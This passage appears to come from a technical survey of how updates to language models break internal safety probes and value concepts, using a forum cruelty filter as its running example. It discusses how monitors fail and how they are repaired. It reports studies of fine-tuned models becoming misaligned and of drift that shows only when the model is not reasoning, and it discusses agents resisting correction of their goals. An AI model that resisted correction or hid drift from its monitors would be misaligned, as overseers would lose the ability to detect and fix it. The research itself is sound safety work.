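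Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, estimated the movement of the old classes from the movement of the new data. They pass each new example x_i through the network before and after training and record the difference δ_i. Each prototype then moves by a weighted average of these differences, in which nearby examples count most:

μ_new = μ_old + Σ_i a_i δ_i / Σ_i a_i, where a_i = exp(−‖f_old(x_i) − μ_old‖² / 2σ²)

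Here σ controls how quickly an example's influence falls with distance. The method needs to store only the prototypes and, during training, the old vectors of the new examples. In a test on 200 kinds of bird, learned in six stages, it raised the final accuracy of plain fine-tuning from 37 to 49 percent. When training already penalized changes to important weights, accuracy rose only from 54 to 56 percent. Yu and colleagues compared the moved prototypes with the true class averages and found that their method corrected only part of the drift.

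One reason is that the method treats drift as a local shift. Suppose an update doubles every value on a line. New examples at 1 and 2 move by 1 and 2, so any weighted average of their movements lies between 1 and 2. An old prototype at 3 will therefore end up between 4 and 5, when it should be at 6. Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, point out that rotations cause similar errors. They instead fit a map P from old to new vectors by minimizing

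average over i of ‖P(f_old(x_i)) − f_new(x_i)‖²

and then apply P to the stored prototypes. In the example, a straight line fitted to the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) takes 3 to 6, as it should. The fit needs no labels, and a linear map worked best in their tests.

They also recomputed the prototypes from the old training data, as an ideal case for comparison. This restored most of the accuracy the system seemed to have lost, so the network could still separate the old classes, just as Duan's updated models still separated harmful from harmless prompts.

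*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) compares the methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After ten stages, final accuracy was 41 percent with the local shifts and 45 percent with the learned map. After twenty stages, it was 32 percent with the local shifts and 36 percent with the learned map. Longer sequences are harder anyway, but Xu and Krawczyk argue that small errors in each map also add up. To reduce these errors, they train a second map from new vectors back to old ones during the main training, and penalize both maps when applying one after the other doesn't return the original vector.

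A learned map can also fail where it has no data. If the forum's operator fits it only on customer-service chats, it may not move the prototype for sarcastic insults correctly.

### Mapping new vectors back to the old ones

An operator can also leave the old reader where it is and move the new vectors to it. Duan passed a set of unlabeled reference inputs through both versions of a model, fitted a map A from each new vector to the corresponding old one, and then gave the old probe h the mapped vectors:

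score = h(A f_new(x))

This realignment requires the reference inputs and either their stored old vectors or a copy of the old model. Duan tested it in 216 cells. In 105 of them, too little had been lost to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. As controls, Duan used random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs, and both made the probes much worse.

A repair counted as successful if the probe regained at least half its lost AUC or got back above 0.70, which is a generous standard. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. Most repairs were much better than that. The probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

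Duan, however, judged the repairs by ranking. Shire and Kim fitted realignment maps to their own updates and then checked the false-alarm rate at the old threshold. They tried ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and a Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections. AUC stayed high with both. But across three groups of nine tests, the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression, and in six, four and three tests of the respective groups with the Procrustes map.

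One possible cause is that least squares pulls its predictions toward the average, which reduces the spread of the scores. If the spread shrank to 80 percent of its old value, false alarms would fall from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. The probe would also miss more hostile messages, even though it would still rank messages in the same order. This explanation is unconfirmed, because Shire and Kim's prediction about the size of the shrinkage failed.

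According to a summary of *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous 2026 paper, realignment doesn't always restore the ranking. The study followed two models through supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning. Most of the gap between old and newly trained probes appeared after the supervised stage. Realignment closed much of that gap, but the realigned probe sometimes still did worse than a newly trained one, and sometimes did worse than the old probe without realignment.

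### Describing a message by its angles to other messages

A probe that never uses the model's own coordinates avoids the need for a map between them. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by the angles between its vector and the vectors of a few hundred reference inputs:

r(x) = [angle(f(x), f(a_1)), ..., angle(f(x), f(a_k))]

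The probe takes these k angles as input. When the model changes, the operator runs the same reference inputs a_1 to a_k through the new version and recomputes the angles. This doesn't require new labels, a copy of the old model or any fitting. Bakker and Louizos join the vectors from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so the method also works for models of different sizes.

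The earlier quarter-turn example shows the advantage. A message at (2, 1) makes angles of about 27 and 63 degrees with reference inputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The turn moves all three vectors but leaves the angles and the probe's score unchanged. The method doesn't protect against an update that adds (3, 0) to all three vectors, which changes the angles to about 11 and 7 degrees. In Shire and Kim's study, ordinary updates disturbed the thresholds partly through shared shifts of this kind.

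Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one language model and applied them to models that other companies had trained, which is harder than following one model through updates. On average, probes based on angles kept at least 85 percent of the above-chance AUC that a probe trained on the new model achieved. Ordinary probes did no better than chance, even between two models with vectors of the same length. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, the angle-based probes also held up better than ordinary ones after quantization and fine-tuning.

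Some probes failed completely when moved to another model, which the averages don't show. A probe trained on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could predict whether that model's answers to math problems would be correct, with an AUC of about 0.79. The best available probe from another model scored 0.52, close to chance. GPT-OSS-20B did contain the information, but its relation to the reference inputs was different. Moving probes also reduced the share of cases caught at a 10 percent false-alarm rate more than it reduced AUC, so an operator would still have to check the threshold after moving a probe.

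### Resetting the threshold

If the probe still ranks prompts well and only its false-alarm rate has changed, the easiest repair is to change the threshold. The operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that 1 percent of them exceed. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons in Shire and Kim's first group.

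Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches. The probe caught 40 percent of them before the Mistral update and 79 percent after it, largely because it was raising so many alarms. Resetting the threshold reduced this to 35 percent. In most other cases, the probe caught about as many as before the update or more.

The stored prompts need no new labels, but the operator relies on an old judgment that they are harmless. The prompts must also resemble the harmless messages the probe now receives. *The Base Case*, another anonymous 2026 paper that Shire and Kim summarize, found that resetting the threshold on harmless inputs from a different population left the false-alarm rate off target.

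An operator without such prompts might use live traffic instead. If 2 percent of last week's messages exceeded the old threshold, for instance, the operator could choose a new one that 2 percent of this week's messages exceed. This assumes that the share of hostile messages hasn't changed. In Shire and Kim's test, the method worked well when 1 percent of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5 percent, the threshold rose too, and on one of the two data sets the probe then caught only 21 to 23 percent of harmful prompts. On the forum, a wave of abuse in the week of an update would make the probe less sensitive just when the moderators needed it. The method adjusts for a change in the messages as if the model had changed, which is the reverse of the mistake that drift detectors make.

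Recomputing the average and spread of each feature has a similar weakness. The original training set was half harmful and half harmless, so its average lay between the two groups. Live traffic is mostly harmless, so subtracting its average moves harmless messages toward the middle and raises their scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, this left false alarms at about 5 to 24 times the target. The same calculation on a balanced set of labeled prompts brought them to 1.0–1.7 times the target.

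According to Shire and Kim, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, another anonymous paper from 2026, shows theoretically that no correction computed only from unlabeled scores can give accurate probabilities after every possible update.

### Whether the model still sorts cases correctly

Suppose realignment worked perfectly, so that A f_new(x) = f_old(x) for every message. Then

h(A f_new(x)) = h(f_old(x))

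and the repaired probe would give every message exactly the score it had before the update. The operator could get the same scores by keeping the old filter and running the old probe on it. A perfect repair would therefore reveal nothing about how the update had changed the filter's own concept of cruelty. If the direction for cruelty had reversed, which can happen to value concepts, the map would simply turn it back.

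In practice the map is imperfect, and its errors can be informative. If the update makes the filter represent sarcastic pile-ons and friendly jokes the same way, no map can separate them again, and the realigned scores will differ from the stored old ones. That difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the old probe may have been wrong about sarcasm, or the community may since have changed its mind about mocking people's spelling. The map is fitted only to pairs of vectors, so it can't show whether a change is an improvement or a loss.

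Successfully moving an old probe to a new model also carries over the probe's shortcuts, including any reliance on alarming words. On the second collection of prompts that Tsatsos used, a classifier given only the prompt text reached an AUC of 0.64. The probes on the four base models scored between 0.67 and 0.84, so alarming words could account for most of the apparent skill of some of them.

The model's behavior can change even if the probe still works. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 paper on compressed models, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, which found that a probe's continued success at recognizing harmful requests did not guarantee that the model still refused them. On the forum, the filter's internal vectors might still separate sarcastic pile-ons from jokes while its output layer lets both through, so the repaired probe would flag pile-ons that the filter passes.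 The operator still needs a moderator's verdict to know which is right about a particular message.

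## When value concepts change their meaning

An old probe may still work on an updated filter whose concept of cruelty has changed, and it may break even if the concept hasn't changed. Three changes are possible.

The mildest change occurs within representation space. The updated filter separates cruel from harmless messages along a new concept direction but classifies every message as it did before, so the concept's extension, the set of messages it covers, stays the same. An old probe may need realignment, but the forum's users see no difference in how the filter sorts messages.

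A concept's extension, the set of cases it covers, can also change. After training on customer-service chats, the filter may no longer classify sarcastic pile-ons as cruel. The direction for cruelty may have barely moved, since a pile-on only has to cross the decision boundary to be classified differently.

In the third case, the filter's entire representation of the forum changes. Suppose the old filter represents each message as something one person wrote to another, and counts it as cruel if the author seems to want to hurt the reader. A larger replacement also represents threads and groups of accounts, so it can recognize a campaign in which fifty people each post one mild joke about the same person, who then leaves the forum in distress. No single author meant much harm, so the old filter would count none of the jokes as cruel. Its concept of cruelty is defined for one author with one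 intention and doesn't refer to anything definite in a campaign, so the old filter provides no label for campaigns that the operator could look up.

An operator can tell the first change from the second by comparing both versions' verdicts on the same messages. Most experiments on value concepts instead measure something such as a direction, a stance or a tendency to act.

### Directions that depend on training and context

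Moral concepts shift when developers turn a base model into a chat model. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven pairs of base and chat models. They looked for five concerns that a psychological theory treats as the foundations of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In each model, they used short scenarios to derive a direction for each concern, then measured how well it separated Reddit posts that people had labeled with that concern from posts about ordinary social norms.

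All seven base models separated all five concerns, and chat training changed the separation differently across models. The separation for care rose by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B, while separation fell for all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. This is evidence that the concepts' representations changed, but it doesn't show whether their extensions did. Weaker separation could mean that the model represents care less distinctly or that it groups the posts differently from the human labelers.

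A concept may not have a single direction within one version of a model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compares, across contexts, the directions that most effectively promote words related to a concept. In early layers, the directions for the same concept were almost at right angles. They became more alike in later layers, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. An operator comparing two versions of a filter should therefore use the same reference inputs in the same surrounding text, or a difference in context may look like a difference between the versions.

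### Reversals within a conversation

Context can even reverse a direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, attached each possible answer in turn, and recorded the model's internal vector as it processed the "yes" or "no". A linear classifier φ learned to score these vectors by whether the answer was factual. For questions q_i with correct answers a_i⁺ and wrong answers a_i⁻, the researchers calculated

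margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

One question was whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. If "no" scores 2 and "yes" scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative total means the model's vectors for wrong answers lie further toward "factual" than its vectors for correct answers.

The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and to give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the factuality margin turned negative. A direction for ethics, which they had found the same way, also reversed. But these directions might have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is nearly always the true or ethical one.

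To control for this, they trained a new factuality classifier on questions with and without the opposite-day instructions, labeling each answer by whether it was really true. A direction that tracked the expected answer would get about half of these examples wrong. They then inserted two ready-made conversations before the test questions. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declared itself a god.

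The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions, such as basic science, but turned negative in both cases for questions about the conversation's own topic. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern. After the chakra conversation, it fell from 99 to 95 percent on general facts and from 78 percent to zero on questions about chakras.

The evidence is weaker for ethics than for factuality, because Lampinen and colleagues applied the control only to factuality. The ethics direction may have reversed on opposite day only because the instructions had reversed the expected answers.

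The factuality results look most like a change in the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A science-fiction story that the model had supposedly written on request had much less effect than a conversation in which it played a part. The model's weights never changed, so this isn't learner drift, and nothing suggests that the model had permanently changed what it treats as true. But a monitor that reads a fixed factuality direction would give wrong readings during such a conversation. If the forum's filter reads whole threads, the operator should check any apparent reversal by giving the filter the same message on its own.

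### Changes in what trained models do

Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it can quickly change a model's stated positions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested four Llama and Qwen models throughout training on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic.

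If v_t(s) is the average probability of stance s at checkpoint t, the drift magnitude between checkpoints t and u is

M_s = v_u(s) − v_t(s)

Drift time measures how early the change happens. It is the share of training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value during that stage.

When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, meaning that nearly all of this change happened in the first 9 percent of training. When they fine-tuned the same starting model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, neutral answers rose by only 0.01, while supportive ones rose by 0.15. They suggest that the first model picked up the cautious style of GPT-3.5, which wrote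 many of the replies in WildChat.

Later training on people's preferences between pairs of answers usually changed stances much less. The preferred and rejected answers in standard data sets tend to express similar values, so they provide little signal for changing the model's values. When the researchers built pairs with clearly different values, the training did change the model's stances.

All this is evidence of changed behavior. A model can become more neutral about immigration while its concepts of fairness, harm and immigration still apply to the same cases. Similarly, a chatbot that starts to hedge about whether a message is cruel may have the same concept of cruelty as before and only have learned to hedge.

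In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured both behavior and representations. They trained four chat models on mathematics or programming, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They tracked seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems.

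For each concept, they compared examples that showed the behavior with examples that didn't, and measured how far apart the two groups' average vectors lay. The separation ratio is

‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ after training / ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ before training

A ratio below 1 means that the groups have moved closer together. Supervised fine-tuning moved the groups closer for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the distances. Behavior also changed more after supervised fine-tuning, by an average of 5.0 percentage points across the alignment measures, compared with 1.5 after reinforcement learning. Changes in separation correlated with changes in behavior for all seven concepts, with absolute correlations from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking.

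These correlations support using internal measurements as a warning, but not as a measure of meaning. The ratio uses only the distance between the two averages, so it misses a reversal of direction. If the averages lie at 3 and −1 and then swap places, the distance is still 4 and the ratio is 1. The correlations also had different signs, so an operator who saw only a smaller distance wouldn't know whether the behavior had improved. Elcock and colleagues suggest that some directions may encode the absence of a behavior, or that some behavioral scores run the other way. The study shows changes in behavior along with changes in representation, but it did not test the concepts' extensions.

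### A model that drifts only when it doesn't reason

The result of a behavioral test can depend heavily on how the model is run. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) built a test of a model's stable tendencies, which Kaplan calls its disposition. One part has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs. A separate model labels the answers, and only a clear refusal of the extra resources counts as aligned.

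Kaplan first checked how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Forty model configurations each answered the self-interest questions twice. The two sets of answers differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, and the 95 percent interval excluded zero in only two of the forty comparisons, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct answers. The last column shows how far the model's vectors moved along a power-seeking direction, as a percentage of the movement in the version trained only on harmful answers.

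| Harmful answers in training | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

An operator who tested with reasoning on would have passed the version trained on 75 percent harmful data, but the same weights gave far fewer aligned answers with reasoning off.

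Kaplan concludes that the drift was there all along and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. The internal readings fit this account, but Kaplan took them with reasoning off, so they don't show what happens inside the model while it reasons. The readings also aren't specific to harm. Training on correct medical advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model's behavior less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from the harmful answers.

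A little reasoning is enough to produce the effect. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, reduced the drop at 75 percent harmful data from 21 points to 5. In another run, meaningless filler seemed to reduce it from 23 points to 15, though this result is less certain. Reasoning may help because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly, or because it gives the original safety training a chance to take effect. The model didn't seem to be hiding bad intentions, since less than 2 percent of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

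Kaplan's experiment shows that the model's behavior changed in a way that depends on a setting, but not that the model has a new concept of excessive power. A model might accept server access it doesn't need and still call the same act overreach when asked about another program that did it.

To test whether a value concept has changed its meaning, an operator could ask both versions of a model to classify the same actions by other agents, in the same context, with reasoning on and off. If the verdicts changed in both conditions, that would be good evidence that the concept now covers different cases. If they changed only within a role-play or only with reasoning off, the concept itself might be intact.

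The cruelty filter is easier to test because it only classifies messages. Even so, its verdicts can change simply because it has become more lenient. In that case, the changed verdicts should mostly concern borderline messages of every kind. If the filter has instead stopped counting sarcasm as cruel, they should mostly concern sarcastic messages, including some it used to flag with high confidence.

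### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

Classification tests work only while the old categories still apply. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considers what happens when they don't. An ontology here is an agent's model of what its environment contains, and a utility function assigns each state in that model a number for how desirable it is. If the agent replaces its ontology, the utility function may no longer apply to anything. For example, an agent that defines temperature by the movement of atoms can't directly use that definition in a quantum model that has no clearly separate atoms.

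One could define the goal by the agent's sensory inputs instead, since these stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this because people usually want changes in the outside world, and an agent might manipulate its own inputs.

De Blanc instead translates the states of the new ontology, O_1, into those of the old one, O_0. The translation φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new state's utility is the average of the old utility function, U, over that distribution.

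In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

To find φ, the procedure also needs a translation in the other direction, which de Blanc calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. It looks for a pair of translations that satisfies two conditions as closely as possible:

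1. Translating a new state into the old model, taking a step there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as taking that step in the new model. The same should hold starting from the old model.
2. A state and its translation should lead the agent to expect the same sensory input.

Let T_0^x and T_1^x be tables of the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and let A_0 and A_1 give the probabilities of each sensory input. With D for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the procedure minimizes

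Σ_x [ D(T_1^x ‖ φ⁻¹T_0^xφ) + D(T_0^x ‖ φT_1^xφ⁻¹) ] + D(A_1 ‖ A_0φ) + D(A_0 ‖ A_1φ⁻¹)

(The last two terms follow the paper's text. Its printed formula has an additional translation in each, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables.)

De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. In the best result from ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor translate into the two ends of the old one. The second place translates into the old second place, and the fourth into the old third. The middle place translates into the old second place with probability 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496. The right end therefore has utility 1 and everywhere else has utility 0, so the agent should still go there.

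The procedure gives a clear answer here because the goal was at an end of the corridor. If the old second place had been worth 10 and the old third place −10, the new middle place would be worth 0.503 × 10 − 0.496 × 10, or about 0.07. The agent would treat it as neutral, although one interpretation makes it very good and the other very bad. The corridor's structure can't determine which is right. The campaign of fifty mild jokes poses the same problem if it resembles both friendly teasing and abuse. Averaging would give it a score but wouldn't determine whether it is cruel.

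The program also found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves, so different runs can produce different translations. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large ontologies.

The procedure has a further gap because it matches only predictions. If two old states lead to exactly the same observations and respond to actions in the same way, the procedure does not penalize swapping them in the translation, even if one is precious and the other worthless. This matters for cruelty if an insult and a joke have the same wording and visible consequences but different intentions.

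### One concept with several successors

Stuart Armstrong's approach keeps several interpretations of a concept until there is evidence for choosing between them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls it "model splintering" when the features underlying a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" when the concept is extended past that break. A concept may have one obvious successor, as energy did when relativity replaced Newtonian physics, or several, as when the old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warmth feels.

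One of Armstrong's examples is an AI system that learns from photographs of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on the image, and every other face has "sad". The reward could refer to the expression or to the word, and the training data fit both interpretations. When the system encounters smiling faces with "sad" written on them, it should produce both interpretations instead of silently choosing one. The new images are useful here even without correct labels, because they show which features can vary independently.

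Similarly, if every cruel message in the filter's training data contained a slur and was meant to hurt, "contains a slur" and "is meant to hurt" would fit the data equally well. The two definitions would differ on slurs used jokingly between friends and on insults without slurs, so the operator could ask moderators about those messages.

When nobody can choose between interpretations, Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one outcome scores 10 by the first interpretation and 0.1 by the second, while another scores 3 by both. Adding the scores themselves ranks the first outcome higher, 10.1 to 6. Adding their natural logarithms gives 0 for the first and about 2.2 for the second, so the outcome that is reasonably good by both interpretations ranks higher.

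Armstrong calls this a placeholder for a fuller method and acknowledges that it fails when the candidates are directly opposed. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks about someone who wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. No outcome after that point satisfies both this wish and the ordinary wish for a high balance. Armstrong answers that a system should ignore such reversals unless the person's behavior points to them. That is sensible, but it requires judging which changes in circumstances are relevant, and people make that judgment using the values that the system is trying to extend.

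A more basic objection is that a value may not be a single concept that can be translated. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value isn't one concept, one plan or one part of the brain. In its example, old friends meet and feel warmth, but the feeling soon fades because the habits that made up the friendship are gone. A translation could likewise preserve a filter's concept of cruelty but lose whatever made the filter respond to cruelty.

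### Many values merging into a simpler one

A system might also revise its values without any crisis, because a simpler value seems to cover several old ones. Richard Ngo calls this *Value systematization*, which he defines as learning to represent earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to how general relativity treats Newtonian mechanics as a special case. Utilitarians, for example, replace many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare, and other people extend their concern for those around them to a much wider circle.

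In Ngo's account, simplicity competes with conservatism, the preservation of existing values and goals. Gradient descent may encourage both, because it changes a network in small steps, which favors existing values, but also tends to find simple solutions. An AI system that values obedience and human morality might come to value what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. One that values appearing trustworthy and having emotional connections with people might come to value influence over them.

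The filter might begin with separate rules against slurs, threats and mocking someone's spelling, and combine them into one rule against "messages that upset people". This would cover the campaign of fifty jokes, which none of the separate rules covers, but also a kind message with news of a death. The opposite process, which Ngo calls value concretization, narrows a value. If all the later training examples of cruelty contained slurs, the filter might keep only the rule about slurs.

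Ngo offers this as a hypothesis, based partly on how people unify their beliefs, as in the physics example. He says there are no examples yet of AI systems doing that at a high level. It is also unclear why a system would need to unify its values. People often settle a conflict between two principles by following whichever feels stronger at the time, and a network could keep both principles and learn an exception for each conflict.

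### Whether to hold a concept fixed

Writers on AI risk have long expected advanced agents to protect their goals. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) surveys the aims that the literature expects such agents to have whatever else they want, including preserving their utility functions and the integrity of their goals. An agent that wants to reduce cruelty has a reason to keep that goal, because a later version with other goals would probably prevent less cruelty.

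This explains why an agent might resist change, but it doesn't show that people should want it to. If the agent's concept of cruelty is wrong, it has the same motive to resist correction. A better reason for people to hold a concept fixed is that they have examined the current version but not its replacement. Further training can change a concept as a side effect, and Ngo thinks systematization would be hard to predict or detect. If the operator treats every change in the filter's verdicts on an anchor set as a fault until someone reviews it, a harmful change can't pass as moral progress.

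Holding a model in place can also limit beneficial changes. Elcock and colleagues added a penalty to supervised fine-tuning for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the original model. The strongest penalty they tried reduced the average change in alignment measures from 4.7 to 2.3 percentage points on two models. It pulled the models back toward their old behavior whether the change had been harmful or beneficial.

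*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that a rigidly defined goal can't govern all the decisions of an intelligence flexible enough for a complex environment. This is somewhat convincing if the goal is defined using categories that the agent will outgrow, as in de Blanc's quantum example. It is less convincing as a general rule, because an agent can be flexible about its methods without changing its goal.

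The best argument for allowing revision comes from human history. Armstrong considers the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women a successful extrapolation, although it contradicted what the original authors intended. Most people now would agree, and would not want an AI system to have fixed the meaning of equality in 1776. One objection is that we judge the extrapolation's success by the values it produced.

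Some improvements to a value concept reverse its verdicts on familiar cases, so a rule that allows revision only for new cases would prevent them. Such a rule would work for the campaign of fifty jokes, which the old filter had no way to classify. But it would have blocked votes for women, because the concept of political equality in 1776 already excluded women, wrongly. The forum's change of mind about mocking people's spelling also reversed an earlier verdict. To allow such reversals without accepting every accidental one, the operator needs someone other than the filter to decide which are improvements.

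## When the labeler can change too

The operator could rely on the forum's moderators, a judge, or the filter itself to decide which reversals are improvements. Their standards can also change, so none of them gives the operator a fixed reference to measure against.

Suppose the filter and a labeler both score messages for cruelty from 0 to 1, and the operator tracks the average of the filter's score minus the labeler's. If the filter's scores for the same messages change by m on average and the labeler's by l, the difference changes by m − l. A fall of 0.1 could mean that the filter became more lenient by 0.1, that the labeler became stricter by 0.1, or that both became much stricter, the labeler slightly more so. If the difference doesn't change, either neither scorer changed or both changed by the same amount on average. Collecting more messages makes the estimate of m − l more precise,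 but the operator still can't determine m or l separately from it.

### People whose standards follow what they see

People can change their standards even when they try not to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The same thing happened in later versions, when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, the students' concept of blue shrank.

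In another experiment, 84 students acted as reviewers on an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33 to about 4 percent. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. The other students, who saw a steady share of unethical proposals, showed no such change. Levari and colleagues tested warnings and payment only with dots, so written guidelines might protect ethical judgments better.

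A successful cruelty filter could have this effect on the forum's moderators. In an extreme case, they might always object to the worst fifth of the messages they see. If the filter drives away most insulting users and the number of cruel messages per 1,000 falls from 200 to 50, the moderators would still object to 200, including 150 they used to accept. The filter's success would therefore make it appear to miss 150 more messages. The real effect is probably much weaker. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports the same kind of expansion when symptoms of mental illness became rarer, but the effects were small.

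Rarity can also make people more reluctant to report what they are looking for. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes this as the typical result. It matters in cancer screening and baggage checks, where *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) says well under 1 percent of cases contain a target. Whether people become stricter or more lenient can depend on whether they learn after each case if they were right. Moderators seldom get such feedback, so the operator shouldn't assume that the moderators' standard will stay the same or move in a particular direction.

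Some changes in people's standards are more deliberate. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade the output of a language model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

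People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". The later criteria may be better because they draw on more cases. Several participants in their study wanted to go back and correct earlier grades, and one twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. An operator who pressed moderators to be consistent might get stable labels that no longer reflected what the moderators thought.

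### A recalibrated scale or a redefined concept

Since the 1970s, organizational psychologists have distinguished three reasons why people's ratings may change. Suppose the moderators rate the forum's messages for cruelty on a seven-point scale, and the average rises from 3 to 4. The messages may have become crueler, which is called alpha change. In beta change, the moderators have recalibrated the scale and now give a 4 to messages that used to get a 3. In gamma change, they have redefined cruelty, for instance to include teasing that many people coordinate against one person.

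In stream-learning terms, alpha change alters which messages arrive, while beta and gamma change are both real drift, because the same message gets a different label. The operator can distinguish alpha change from the other two by asking the moderators to rate old messages again. To distinguish beta from gamma change, the operator has to look at which ratings changed. Beta change recalibrates the scale, which raises or lowers ratings but keeps the messages in the same order, whereas gamma change redefines the concept, which can change the order. The experiment with dots couldn't have revealed this kind of redefinition, because the dots varied only from purple to blue. The practitioners' shift from "all" to "most" proper nouns looks like recalibration, while the criteria they wanted to add look like redefinition.

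### Judges that change between versions

An LLM judge's provider can replace it without warning, even though the judge doesn't get tired or see fewer insults as the forum improves. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions from the same provider, and the severity of scoring changed in all five. The largest change was 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a school had switched between those two models from one year to the next, its students' writing would have seemed to get much worse.

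The provider of one of the 12 models withdrew access partway through the study. So an operator who relies on a hosted judge may be unable to rerun the old judge when a comparison requires it.

Agreement with human scores changed along with severity in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would change. This is somewhat reassuring, since an operator who regularly checked agreement with people might have noticed. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was also enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest would have required about 100 essays.

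A calibration based on human-scored essays removed nearly all of the 133-point shift, but it didn't remove the judges' disagreements about individual essays. Zhang and Yang, whose judges scored research proposals, explain why with a simple model of a judge:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of an item on several criteria, w gives the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g converts the total into a score.

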